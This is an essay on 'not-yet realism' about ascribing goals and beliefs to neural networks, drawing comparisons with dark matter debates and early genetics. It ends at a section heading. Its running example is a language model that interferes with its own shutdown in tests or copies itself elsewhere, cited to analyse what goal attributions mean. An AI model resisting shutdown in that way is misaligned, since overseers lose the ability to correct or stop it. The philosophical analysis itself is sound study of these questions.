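# Not-yet realism about the goals and beliefs of neural networks, and the comparison with early genetics

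## What it means to be a realist about a model's goals and beliefs

Researchers who study artificial neural networks often describe them with words that people use about one another. They say that a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, believes that the capital of France is Paris, or that it wants to avoid shutdown. A statement that a network has a certain goal, belief or plan is called an attribution. The usual evidence for an attribution is behaviour, such as answering "Paris" however people phrase the question, or taking steps during a test that keep the model running. But a speaker who uses "believes" or "wants" normally also implies that the network contains some state that produces this behaviour and would affect what the model does in situations nobody has tried.

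Researchers often attribute a goal or belief to a network when nobody has found an internal state that corresponds to it. They can take the attribution literally, as a statement about something real in the network, or hold back until they know more about what that something would be. Older sciences have faced the same choice. Geneticists spoke of genes decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of, and astronomers today speak of dark matter, a name for whatever accounts for the extra gravitational effects they observe in galaxies. Martens (2022) argued in *Dark Matter Realism* that it is too early to be a realist about dark matter, because the concept still has too little content. A not-yet realist, in Martens's sense, declines to read claims about a particular posited thing literally for as long as the evidence leaves it too unclear what the thing is. Martens did not write about AI,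 so applying this position to neural networks needs its own defence.

### Belief and goal in the ordinary sense

To believe something, in the philosophical sense, is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that one has a head and that a coffee mug is on the desk, which few people ever stop to think about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the difference between believing and wanting as one of direction of fit. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. Roughly, a belief is a state that represents how things are, and a goal is a state that directs action toward an outcome.

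Confusing a model's goals with its beliefs would be a serious mistake. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out, or may have one as its goal. Finding the right concepts active inside a network is also not enough, since activity for *kill* and *humans* fits both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

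Beliefs and goals produce behaviour only in combination. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella if they want to stay dry, and leaves it at home if they like getting wet. An observer who sees only the umbrella has to guess at the belief and the desire together, and several pairs of guesses will fit. The same problem arises with a model that interferes with its own shutdown. It may have the goal of staying on, or the goal of finishing its task and a belief that shutdown would prevent that. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well.

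Many philosophers and cognitive scientists define belief by its causal role, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides into what typically produces a belief, what actions it typically causes and how it interacts with other mental states. They disagree about whether filling that role requires a stored representation or only a set of dispositions. According to the entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with a desire similarly tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. A researcher can attribute a goal to a network without claiming that the network has the feelings. Chalmers proposes looser counterparts of belief and desire that do not require a mind. In this looser sense, even a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and aim for 70.

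It is easy to be a realist about the thermostat's goal, because anyone who opens the case can find the part that holds the set temperature and see how it controls the switch. Researchers can also look inside a language model, but they find numbers, and it is harder to tell which of them, if any, represent a goal.

### Inside a network

Mathematically, a language model is a function. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To compute these probabilities, the network turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of blocks. Each block updates the lists based on other tokens in the sequence, and the last layers convert the result into probabilities. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every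 input. The weights are the numbers that determine how each step is calculated, and after training they stay the same for every input. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions.

A training program sets the model's weights automatically. It runs the model on text from the internet and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After many repetitions, the model predicts well. It has also picked up other information, such as facts about geography, because this helps it complete text like "Paris is the capital of". Nobody labels any weight as part of a belief or a goal during training.

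Chalmers suggests that if a network has beliefs, its standing beliefs would lie in its weights, and the judgements it is making at the moment would lie in its activations. A standing belief is the kind a person still has while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

Researchers look for such things with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. For example, researchers might record the activations while a model reads a few thousand sentences, half of them in the past tense, and fit a weighted sum that separates the past-tense sentences from the rest. If the sum also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about tense, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing some activations or weights and observing how the model's behaviour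 changes. If they push the activations toward "past" and the model switches to past-tense verbs, they have some evidence that it relies on what the probe found.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. To identify a mechanism, researchers need more than a successful probe. They have to find the internal components and show that these play definite causal roles in what the whole system does, so behaviour remains part of the evidence even when researchers can examine the network's internals. Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal pattern that represents something, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. "The model believes that the capital is Paris" specifies a content but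 not a vehicle. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, so there may be no single vehicle at the level researchers examine.

### Summaries and hidden things

Psychologists had trouble with words for inner states long before language models existed. In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought that much of this trouble came from confusing two kinds of term. An intervening variable only summarises relations among observed things. For example, to say that a wire has a certain electrical resistance is to say that a given voltage will produce a given current. A hypothetical construct is a thing or process that a theorist claims exists beyond the observations it explains, and their example is the electron.

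Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs differ in their logical relation to the evidence. The statement about resistance, an intervening variable, is true if and only if the law relating volts to amperes holds. A hypothetical construct can imply a law without the law implying the construct. For example, a physicist can derive the law $PV = K$, that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature, from the hypothesis that a gas consists of small particles obeying the laws of mechanics, plus some simplifying assumptions. But nobody can derive the particles from $PV = K$, because the law could hold even if there were none. MacCorquodale and Meehl use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's phrase "surplus meaning" for what the particle hypothesis adds to the law.

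A single word can switch from one use to the other. The psychologist Clark Hull gave a formula for habit strength, roughly how firmly an animal has learned a response:

$${}_SH_R = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\,e^{-jt}\,e^{-ut'}\,(1-e^{-iN})$$

Here $w$ is the amount of reward, $t$ the delay before it arrives, $t'$ the mismatch in timing between stimulus and response, and $N$ the number of rewarded trials; the other letters are constants. If "habit strength" is only a name for the right-hand side, asking whether it exists just means asking whether the formula fits the experiments. But if Hull also uses the term for some state of the animal's nervous system, he could be wrong about habit strength even if the formula fits perfectly.

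Attributions to networks have the same ambiguity. Suppose researchers put a model through hundreds of versions of a shutdown test, varying the wording of the instructions and the amount of work left, and fit a formula for how often it interferes with shutdown. If "wants to avoid shutdown" abbreviates that formula, nobody who accepts the results can dispute the attribution, but the attribution gives no reason to expect anything the formula doesn't already cover. If the phrase names a state that causes the interference, the attribution could be false even if every result is correct. It would also give researchers reason to expect more, for instance that intervening on the right activations would stop the interference in all the versions at once.

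MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted hypothetical constructs but objected when theorists began using them without saying so. Psychoanalysts introduced libido as a general term for sexual needs, but soon described it as flowing, damming up and turning into anxiety, none of which could follow from a general term. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought a hypothetical construct should at least be compatible with what the neighbouring science knows, and nothing in nervous tissue was known to behave like fluid in a pipe. Someone who predicts that a model will copy itself to another computer because it "wants to avoid shutdown" makes the same mistake if the only evidence for the want is a test score.

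*The gene in search of an identity* (Falk, 1984) describes early genes as hypothetical constructs that geneticists accepted "as if" they were real, while leading figures such as Wilhelm Johannsen and Thomas Morgan were wary of saying what a gene was. By the 1980s, in Falk's account, molecular findings had moved the term some way back toward meaning an intervening variable.

### The three parts of scientific realism

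Scientific realism combines three commitments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Realism*. The metaphysical commitment is that a world exists independently of anyone's mind. The semantic commitment is that statements about unobserved things should be read literally, as claims about that world that are either true or false. The epistemological commitment is that science can find out which are true.

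Idealists deny that the world is independent of minds. Some followers of Kant deny it in a subtler way, holding that the world science studies depends partly on the ideas people bring to it. This matters little to the dispute over neural networks, because hardly anyone doubts that a network's weights have the values they do regardless of what people think about them.

The logical empiricists, or positivists, of the early twentieth century, including Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, rejected the literal reading. They held that a statement has meaning only if someone can verify it, so they defined words for unobserved things in terms of observations. "Electron," for example, might mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. On this view, "the model wants to avoid shutdown" would be shorthand for a test procedure and its result. In effect, they treated every term for an unobserved thing as an intervening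 variable, however good the evidence for the thing. In 1948, MacCorquodale and Meehl wrote that even positivists no longer thought observation statements captured the full meaning of statements about electrons.

Bas van Fraassen agrees with realists that theories should be read literally, but rejects their epistemological commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, and that a scientist who accepts a theory need believe no more than that. Because this is a view about the aim of science, individuals are still free to believe in electrons. A follower of van Fraassen could grant that a model either has the goal of avoiding shutdown or lacks it, and still ask only that a theory be right about all of the model's observable behaviour.

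Keeling and Street ask similar questions about the claim that a language model has a certain degree of confidence in something. Researchers measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, by repeating a question and counting the answers, or by checking the probability that the model gives to the word "True". If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, they credit it with about 95% confidence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean this literally. They say it can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence about films and many other things, not only about which token comes next. Many researchers also want honest models as well as useful numbers. They distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a person with well-judged confidence, which makes little sense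 unless the model has some confidence to report. Keeling and Street find the evidence that models have confidence inconclusive, and they warn that current measurements may be unreliable even if models do have it.

Their case for the literal reading concerns what researchers intend. But people can intend a statement literally and still be able to say very little about what would make it true, which is the problem Martens sees with dark matter. Unlike the logical empiricists, who permanently denied literal meaning to all talk of unobserved things, Martens withholds it only from talk of dark matter, because of the current evidence, and would restore it if the evidence improved.

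A not-yet realist would therefore neither affirm nor deny that a model wishes to avoid shutdown. They would ask what the network must contain for the attribution to be true, and would suspend judgement if the only available answer were "whatever makes it interfere". There might be a stronger case for the belief about Paris, depending on how much researchers have learned about each state beyond the behaviour that led them to posit it.

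## Dark matter: the argument for waiting, and the replies to it

Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain, and clusters of galaxies bend passing light more than their visible matter should. Astronomers explain both by positing dark matter. In the standard model of cosmology, known as ΛCDM, dark matter makes up 27% of the mass and energy in the universe, ordinary luminous matter 5%, and dark energy the other 68%. Nearly all cosmologists accept dark matter, but Martens thinks realism about it is a large further step, because he doubts that anyone can say a thing exists while knowing almost nothing about what it is.

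### From a full description to a thin one

Physicists have precise ideas about what dark matter might be. One candidate is the weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP, a hypothetical particle subject to gravity and at least one other force, which is about as strong as the weak nuclear force or weaker. Martens picks a fully specified version with a mass of 2.8 TeV, roughly 3,000 times that of a proton. Apart from annihilating in pairs into ordinary particles at a stated rate, these particles do not interact with each other, and they account for the whole 27%. This is a thick description, meaning that it specifies what kind of thing dark matter is and what properties it has, so someone who believes in this particle knows what they believe in, as they would with an electron.

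But the evidence fits many other candidates equally well. Axions are much lighter particles that physicists proposed to solve a separate puzzle about the strong nuclear force. Sterile neutrinos interact through gravity and only faintly through the weak force. The possible masses of the viable candidates span 90 orders of magnitude. The evidence can't narrow this range much because all of it comes from gravitational effects, such as the rotation of galaxies, the bending of light and the growth of cosmic structure. Experiments that look for dark matter particles by other means have found none, although they have ruled out some of the stronger interactions with ordinary matter.

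Martens therefore asks what the candidates have in common. If he counts only the mainstream ones, each is a massive field that would make up 27% of the universe's mass and energy and produce the observed gravitational effects. If it is a particle, its mass lies between about $10^{-22}$ and $10^{13}$ electronvolts, a range of 35 orders of magnitude. This common description does not specify which other forces, if any, act on the field, or whether it interacts with itself.

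Including less popular proposals makes the core thinner. Dark matter could consist of black holes left over from the early universe, or it could be a fluid that behaves as matter in some places and more like an extra force in others. Or there could be no new matter, and Einstein's theory of gravity could need changing. These proposals share with WIMPs only that they contribute 27% of the budget or act as if they did. This description is thin because it tells people little more than what the posited thing explains. It makes "dark matter" a placeholder, a term for whatever plays a certain causal role, when nothing is known about the realiser, the thing that plays it. Martens grants that physicists have heavily criticised the unorthodox proposals, and he puts the content that the evidence supports somewhere between the mainstream core and the thinnest one.

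He illustrates the danger with the early gene, which he compares to the "dormitive virtue" in Molière's play, the power to cause sleep that supposedly explains why opium makes people sleepy. The thin core of dark matter is a similarly weak explanation. Several of the specific models would explain more than dark matter. Axions would solve the puzzle about the strong nuclear force, and some sterile neutrinos would explain why ordinary neutrinos have mass. The shared core explains neither, and most of the testable predictions also come from specific models. A realist about the core can't count these successes in its favor, because the evidence has not yet singled out one of those models.

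### Why the doubt concerns meaning

The philosopher Ian Hacking had argued against realism in astronomy in 1989, for a different reason. Vaynberg (2024), in *The Light of the Dark*, explains that Hacking based belief in unobserved things on the ability to manipulate them. Physicists can spray electrons at a target and use them to study something else, but nobody can do this with a galaxy. Hacking's main example was the gravitational lens, a massive object that bends light from objects behind it. He doubted that astronomers could establish that a lens was at a given place, since they cannot manipulate it and must rely on indirect observation and models.

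Everyone in that dispute knows what a gravitational lens is, but Martens argues that people don't know what type of thing dark matter is. The problem therefore starts with the semantic part of realism, the literal reading of the claim. If physicists detected dark matter particles in a laboratory, they would largely answer both worries, because they would have something to experiment on and would begin to learn what it was.

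Martens calls his argument naturalistic because it rests on the current evidence in cosmology and particle physics rather than on a general theory of meaning like that of the logical empiricists. The argument also changes the usual order of the debate. Philosophers usually decide whether to read a claim literally before they ask whether science can find out if it is true. For dark matter, new data could settle both questions together, because data that identified dark matter would also give the term its missing content.

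Denying that dark matter exists is no safer on this view, because the term has too little content for either the claim or its denial to commit anyone to much. Martens mainly argues that realism is premature, and when pressed for a position he leans toward agnosticism. He has no doubt that something is missing, because luminous matter and Einstein's theory together give the wrong predictions.

### Believing a little, or believing in a list

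A realist could try to match their belief to the evidence by accepting only the thin core. The philosopher Dudley Shapere similarly recommended realism about the existence of gravitational lenses and agnosticism about the exact values of some of their properties. Martens accepts this for lenses, since every measurement has limited precision and every realist therefore leaves some values open.

The dark matter realist leaves much more open. What they believe in could be ancient black holes, or a particle so light that its quantum wavelength is about 3,000 light-years. Martens thinks it would be more reasonable to call oneself a realist about electrons because one believes in muons, which are at least particles of a similar kind. He concludes that this "minimal realism" about dark matter is much closer to agnosticism than to realism about electrons.

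The realist might instead replace the vague core with a list and believe that dark matter is WIMPs, or axions, or black holes, and so on. Each item has a clear meaning, so the list does too. An anti-realist can then clearly deny that any of the listed things exists, though Martens finds no evidence for that denial. But a person who accepts the list still can't say which of several radically different things they believe in, and the list contains only the possibilities that physicists have thought of.

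This is the least settled part of Martens's case. A list of candidates is informative because it excludes everything not on it, and a long list of similar particles would be less worrying than a short one that mixed particles with changes to gravity. So a lot depends on how alike the candidates have to be, and Martens gives no rule for this. He expects grey cases between dark matter and electrons and says he might have nothing general to offer about them, though he thinks dark matter itself is a clear case.

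### Why being right later would not help

Martens says that even if physicists eventually find a WIMP that accounts for all the effects, people who had believed in dark matter all along would not have been justified. They could not tell from the evidence at the time what they were believing in. In his words, "To be a realist about the unknown is to not be a realist." Confidence that physics will one day fill the gap doesn't justify the belief either. Physicists know that quantum theory and Einstein's theory of gravity fit together badly, but they can't tell from this what should replace either one.

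The history of dark matter supports him. In the 1930s, when Fritz Zwicky considered dark matter in galaxy clusters, astronomers thought the missing mass was ordinary matter too dim to see, such as burnt-out stars and dark clouds. Later surveys found far too little such matter to account for it. A realist of the 1930s who agreed with those astronomers would have been right that something was missing but wrong about what it was.

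### Fixing reference with a few properties

Vaynberg (2024) replies in *Realism and the detection of dark matter* that Martens asks for more description than a realist needs. On this view, the issue is whether the term "dark matter" refers to something real, which depends on how scientific terms come to refer to things.

Philosophers have two simple theories of what a scientific term refers to, and both have problems. On the descriptive theory, a term refers to whatever fits the description that scientists attach to it. But scientists revise their descriptions. Hao points out in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that early physicists took electrons to have a definite position at all times. Quantum mechanics later dropped that idea, so on a strict descriptive theory the early physicists' word "electron" referred to nothing. On the causal theory, a term refers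 to whatever causes certain effects, even if scientists are mistaken about it. This makes it too hard for a term to refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. If "phlogiston" meant whatever causes combustion, it would have referred to oxygen, and phlogiston would exist.

The philosopher Stathis Psillos combined the two. In the version that Hao sets out, a term $t$ refers to a thing $x$ if and only if

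$$x \text{ causes the phenomena } \phi \quad\text{and}\quad D(x)$$

where $D$ describes how $x$ is supposed to cause them. Oxygen plays a part in combustion, but not in the way chemists thought phlogiston did, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Psillos recognised that $D$ has to be the right size. If it contains too much, a small error leaves the term without a referent, and if it contains too little, several different things will fit.

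Vaynberg thinks ΛCDM describes dark matter in the right amount of detail. Dark matter does not consist of baryons (the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons), and it is electrically neutral. It interacts through gravity and behaves like a collisionless fluid, meaning that two clouds of it would pass through each other without slowing down. Psillos calls such properties kind-constitutive, because they make something a member of its kind. The description leaves out whether dark matter is a particle because ΛCDM works without that information. By comparison, the core that Martens extracts describes the effects of dark matter but not the properties that produce them, so Vaynberg thinks even dim ordinary matter could fit it. Vaynberg and Martens therefore agree that a bare placeholder is not enough for realism.

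Vaynberg also argues that astronomers have already detected something with these properties. The Bullet Cluster is two clusters of galaxies that have collided. Most of the ordinary matter in such clusters is hot gas between the galaxies, and when the clusters met, the two bodies of gas dragged on each other and slowed. In 2006, Douglas Clowe and colleagues mapped the gas from its X-rays and the total mass from how it distorts the light of more distant galaxies. The centre of the mass was well away from the centre of the gas, so something heavy and invisible had apparently gone straight through the collision. Astronomers can infer this by assuming only that mass bends light, which every serious theory of gravity implies, though they would need a complete theory of gravity to work out how much mass is there.

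The philosopher William Vanderburgh accepted that these observations locate dark matter but denied that they establish that it is real, because nobody has yet determined its nature. In the dissertation, Vaynberg answers that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, since scientists can show that a thing exists before they know which type it is. Another critic, Adán Sus, suggested that a different theory of gravity might reproduce the observations without dark matter. Vaynberg replies that no such theory has succeeded, and that the leading attempts add "dark fields" that would count as dark matter if they had the right properties.

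That last reply secures a referent for "dark matter" by letting the term cover more kinds of thing. Particles, black holes and fields could all count as dark matter, which is close to the variety that made Martens hesitate. We do learn from the Bullet Cluster that the missing mass can separate from ordinary gas. But a speaker can refer to dark matter successfully and still have very little idea what they have committed themselves to.

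### What the properties let in and leave out

Allzén (2026), in a paper also titled *Dark Matter Realism*, checks whether the four properties correctly pick out dark matter. Ordinary neutrinos have all four, since they contain no baryons, carry no charge, respond to gravity and pass through one another freely. Physicists detected neutrinos long ago, which contradicts Vaynberg's claim that no confirmed entity fits the description. Yet neutrinos can't be the main component of dark matter, because they move so fast that they stream out of small clumps and smooth away the structure from which galaxies grow.

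How serious this problem is depends on what "dark matter" covers. Martens, in *Detecting the Dark*, asks whether anyone has detected cosmological dark matter "beyond neutrinos", which allows neutrinos to count as a small part of it. Allzén uses the term only for the dominant component. A defender of Psillos could also reply that the first half of his formula requires the referent to cause the phenomena, which neutrinos mostly do not. That would exclude neutrinos, but it would also mean that the four properties do not single out a kind on their own, contrary to Vaynberg's claim.

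The properties also exclude candidates that physicists still take seriously. In some models, dark matter particles scatter off one another inside galaxies and so are not collisionless. In others, dark matter has its own version of electromagnetism and can cool and form discs. Vaynberg could loosen the requirement to "nearly collisionless at the scales that astronomers have observed". Allzén objects that this describes how dark matter behaves under certain conditions, and that many different things could behave that way. Galaxies act like a collisionless fluid on large enough scales, even though they contain ordinary matter.

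Much of the difficulty comes from properties that only exclude things. Oxygen atoms do not have exactly one proton, but that is true of every element except hydrogen. Knowing that oxygen atoms have eight protons is far more useful, because a chemist can work out from it how oxygen reacts. Calling dark matter "non-baryonic" is like saying that oxygen atoms do not have exactly one proton. WIMPs, axions and primordial black holes are all non-baryonic, each for a different reason.

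Allzén challenges the traditional form of scientific realism but does not conclude that people should stop believing in dark matter. That form of realism developed alongside twentieth-century particle physics, where detecting a particle both showed that it existed and supplied a detailed description of it. Cosmologists may have to work for a long time without such detections, and Allzén suggests that philosophers may need to revise realism to suit cosmology.

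Hao proposes that what scientists can do in an experiment can also fix what a term refers to. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas in which things burned unusually well. He called it "dephlogisticated air" and explained it with a false theory, but he had isolated oxygen, and chemists can still make it by his method. Hao argues that the term referred to oxygen largely because of this practical success. If that is right, a term can refer to something without a thick and accurate description of it. But nobody has isolated dark matter, so this argument does not yet help the dark matter realist.

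### A different account of realism

In *How to be a scientific realist*, Menon accepts that the shared core is as thin as Martens says, but thinks the problem lies in the usual way of stating realism. That approach explains meaning through truth and reference, so dark matter theorists appear to need a common description of what they refer to. They don't have one, which would leave their ordinary statements about dark matter with almost no content, and Menon thinks this result is absurd.

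On the alternative view, a word's meaning lies in the inferences that speakers make with it. Part of what "rattlesnake" means is that anyone who says there is a rattlesnake on the path is committed to there being a reptile there. Menon then distinguishes descriptive uses of words from other uses. If Cassius and Brutus are in Rome, it makes sense to ask where Rome is, but if they are in cahoots, it makes no sense to ask where the cahoots are. A realist about dark matter uses the term descriptively, like "Rome", and thinks that using it this way helps explain why theories containing it succeed.

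WIMP theorists and axion theorists draw different inferences from "dark matter", so on this account they mean different things by it. Both can still be realists, because they agree to use the term descriptively and point to the same successes, mainly in explaining observations of galaxy clusters. Supporters of modified gravity give more weight to the rotation of single galaxies, where their theories have often done better. Menon doesn't say which side is right, but wants them to be able to argue about the evidence, so that the anti-realist no longer wins just because the term has too little meaning.

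Menon's proposal gives a believable account of how working physicists talk. It is less helpful to someone outside the field who wants to know what the universe contains. One team describes a heavy particle and another a very light one, and the evidence does not yet favour either. The teams' agreement on how to use the term "dark matter" does not tell an outsider which particle to believe in. The proposal therefore lets more people count as realists, but it does not reduce the underdetermination.

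### Three questions about a posited state

The debate suggests three questions that a researcher can ask about anything they have posited but not yet identified, including a state inside a neural network. The questions are this report's own. Martens does not present his argument as a test, and some of his critics would not accept it as one.

1. What does the evidence show about it, beyond the effects that led people to posit it?
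2. Do the remaining candidates differ in kind, or only in detail?
3. What new observation would separate them?

A researcher who cannot answer the first question may only have renamed the effects, as Molière's doctors did when they said that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Dark matter researchers have a partial answer, since the Bullet Cluster shows that the missing mass does not slow down as gas does when galaxy clusters collide.

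Realists can disagree about details, just as astronomers can accept that a gravitational lens exists without having measured its exact properties. But the candidates for dark matter include particles, black holes and changes to the theory of gravity, so a person who believes in "one of these" has not settled what sort of thing they believe in. The case for suspending judgement weakens as the remaining candidates become more alike.

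Asking what observation would separate the candidates keeps the suspension of judgement tied to the evidence. A detector on Earth might record atomic nuclei recoiling from collisions with WIMPs, which would favour WIMPs over black holes. Another measurement of the total amount of dark matter would do much less to separate them. If nobody can describe an observation that would tell the candidates apart, the suspension may never end, a possibility Martens explicitly leaves open.

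## The gene from Mendel to Morgan: a unit known only by its effects

Between 1900 and the early 1930s, geneticists used the gene to predict the results of crosses, work out that chromosomes carry genes, and map the order of genes along them, all without knowing what a gene was. Martens compares the early gene to the "dormitive virtue" that Molière's doctors used to explain why opium causes sleep, though the gene was much more useful.

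### Mendel's ratios

In 1865 Gregor Mendel reported experiments on garden peas. He crossed a yellow-seeded variety with a green-seeded one, and the first generation of hybrids had only yellow seeds. When he bred from the hybrids, green seeds reappeared, about one for every three yellow.

The ratio follows from a simple assumption. In modern notation, each plant has two elements for seed colour, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. A hybrid has one element for yellow ($A$) and one for green ($a$), so half of its egg cells carry $A$ and half carry $a$, and the same goes for its pollen. The second generation is then

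$$\tfrac14\,AA + \tfrac12\,Aa + \tfrac14\,aa$$

Yellow is dominant, so one $A$ is enough to make a seed yellow, and three quarters of the seeds are yellow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, one third of these are pure dominant and two thirds are hybrid. The two kinds look the same, but a breeder can tell them apart by letting them fertilise themselves, since only the hybrids will have green offspring. Mendel also crossed plants that had yellow, round seeds with plants that had green, wrinkled ones. The four combinations of traits appeared in the second generation in a ratio of 9:3:3:1, which is what two separate 3:1 ratios give if the traits are independent.

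Mendel called the visible traits *Merkmale* and the hidden things behind them *Elemente*. He claimed that the elements, whatever they are, separate in equal numbers when the plant forms its reproductive cells. A steady ratio of two to one would have counted against this claim. As Vicedo (1990) points out in *The Chromosome Theory of Mendelian Inheritance*, Mendel did not argue that some flowers are red because they contain something that produces red, which would have been an empty appeal to a "dormitive virtue".

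### A word without a hypothesis

Several botanists obtained similar results in 1900 and drew attention to Mendel's paper. By then biologists had many theories about what the hereditary units were, and the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen wanted a word that did not depend on any of them. In 1909 he shortened Hugo de Vries's "pangene" to "gene". He used it to express only the idea that "something" in the gametes (the egg and sperm or pollen cells) helps determine a property of the developing organism.

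Johannsen had worked with self-fertilising beans. Within a line descended from one plant, some seeds were larger than others, but breeding from the largest or the smallest did not produce a lasting change in size. The differences came from growing conditions, so a bean's appearance was a poor guide to what it would pass on. He called the appearance the phenotype and the inherited constitution the genotype. A gene belonged to the genotype, and a geneticist could identify it only through differences in the phenotype.

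*The gene in search of an identity* quotes Johannsen as saying that the lack of any settled idea about the nature of genes did not affect research, and that it was enough to be certain that genes existed. So minimal a description had a practical drawback, because a "something" with so few properties can be used to explain almost any result.

Traits that vary continuously, such as height, seemed at first not to fit Mendel's scheme at all. Herman Nilsson-Ehle and Edward East explained them by supposing that several genes each add a little. Suppose that three genes affect the height of a plant, and that each comes in a neutral form and a form that adds one centimetre. A plant has two copies of each gene, so it can have anything from zero to six of the extra centimetres. If two plants that are hybrid for all three genes mate, and the genes pass on independently, the seven heights appear in the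 proportions

$$1:6:15:20:15:6:1$$

With added variation from soil and weather, this looks like a smooth bell curve. But a geneticist who is free to add genes can fit a great many curves. Thomas Hunt Morgan had already complained about this method in 1909: "If one factor will not explain the facts, then two are invoked." He accepted that it was useful for organising results, but thought its users were inventing causes to fit the facts and then using those causes to explain the same facts.

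In 1912 East answered that the gene was a notation, like the symbols of algebra or chemistry, and that geneticists should use it wherever it described the results of breeding. This led to an odd dispute about whether genes change. William Castle, who had bred piebald rats, thought that crossing altered the hereditary units themselves. East replied that a gene "must be fixed and unchangeable" because a changing symbol would be useless for describing changing traits. He was defending the gene's stability as a rule of notation rather than as a discovery. Castle conceded in 1919 that the terminology of constant genes could cover every known kind of inheritance. Falk concludes that Castle's interpretation of the rats was less helpful, but not wrong.

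At this stage Morgan's complaint was fair. The gene was a way of summarising ratios, and when a ratio didn't fit, geneticists could posit another gene. Over the next few years they lost much of this freedom because they tied genes to chromosomes, which they could see under a microscope.

### Sturtevant's map

Chromosomes are thread-like bodies visible in the nucleus of a dividing cell. In 1902 and 1903 Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri noticed that chromosomes behave much as Mendel's elements should. They come in pairs, one from each parent, and the members of a pair go into different gametes. If genes were parts of chromosomes, this behavior would explain Mendel's ratios.

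Morgan was not persuaded, and according to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, he raised two difficulties in 1910. First, paired chromosomes lie against each other before they separate, and if their material mixed then, it was hard to see how the elements could separate cleanly. Second, genes on one chromosome should be inherited together, so there should be about as many groups of traits as pairs of chromosomes, and he saw no evidence of that.

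His own fruit flies soon gave him new evidence. Some traits passed to offspring together more often than chance would allow, but not always. Frans Alfons Janssens had described paired chromosomes exchanging segments, which geneticists now call crossing over. Morgan reasoned that two genes on one chromosome stay together unless an exchange happens between them, and that an exchange is more likely the further apart they are. His undergraduate student Alfred Sturtevant realized that he could use the frequency of exchange to measure the distance between genes. He published the result in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in Drosophila* (Sturtevant, 1913). Sex-linked factors are genes on the X chromosome.

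ROTEL's *Calculating map distances with a dihybrid testcross* gives the counts from one of Sturtevant's crosses. He mated mutant females, which had white eyes and miniature wings, with normal males, which had red eyes and long wings. Each daughter had one mutant and one normal X chromosome. He then mated the daughters with mutant males, so that each grandchild's appearance would show which genes its mother had passed on.

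| Eyes and wings | Flies | How the mother's genes compare with her parents' |
|---|---|---|
| Red, long | 395 | Same combination |
| White, miniature | 382 | Same combination |
| White, long | 225 | New combination |
| Red, miniature | 247 | New combination |

If the two genes had passed on independently, all four classes would have been about equal. The share of new combinations was

$$\frac{225+247}{395+382+225+247} = \frac{472}{1249} \approx 38\%$$

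Sturtevant pooled this cross with others and found new combinations in 1,643 of 4,749 flies, or 34.6%. Nobody knew the length of a chromosome, so, according to Caltech, he defined one unit of distance as one percent crossing over. In the pooled data, the genes for white eyes and miniature wings are 34.6 units apart.

A map does more than rename the recombination percentages, because distances along a line have to fit together. Suppose that genes $A$ and $B$ recombine in 5% of offspring, and $B$ and $C$ in 3%. If the genes lie on a line, $A$ and $C$ must recombine in about 8% of offspring if $B$ is between them, or about 2% if it isn't. A third cross, with $A$ and $C$, shows which order is right. If it gave 15%, something would be wrong with the idea of a line. A Macmillan textbook reports that Sturtevant's results confirmed the linear arrangement, and that the percentages add up across sufficiently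 short regions.

Over longer stretches the sum comes out too high, and the reason lies in how a breeder detects an exchange. If chromosomes cross over once between $A$ and $B$ and again between $B$ and $C$, the second exchange undoes the first as far as $A$ and $C$ are concerned. They end up together again, and a breeder who looks only at those two traits counts no exchange at all. Let $r_{AB}$ be the proportion of offspring in which $A$ and $B$ have recombined. If exchanges in the two stretches are independent, the observed proportion for the outer pair is

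$$r_{AC} = r_{AB} + r_{BC} - 2\,r_{AB}\,r_{BC}$$

For 5% and 3% this gives 7.7%, close to the sum of 8%. For 30% and 25% it gives 40%, well below the sum of 55%. (Real exchanges are not quite independent, since one tends to prevent another nearby.) Geneticists therefore measure long distances by adding up many short ones.

Unlike the geneticists criticised in 1909, Sturtevant did not have to invent another gene when the distances failed to add up. The physical picture that led him to expect them to add up also explained where they should not, and a breeder could check this by following a gene between the other two. But all of the numbers came from counting flies, so a sceptic could still say that the line was a diagram of the results and that its resemblance to a chromosome proved nothing.

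### Chromosomes that failed to separate

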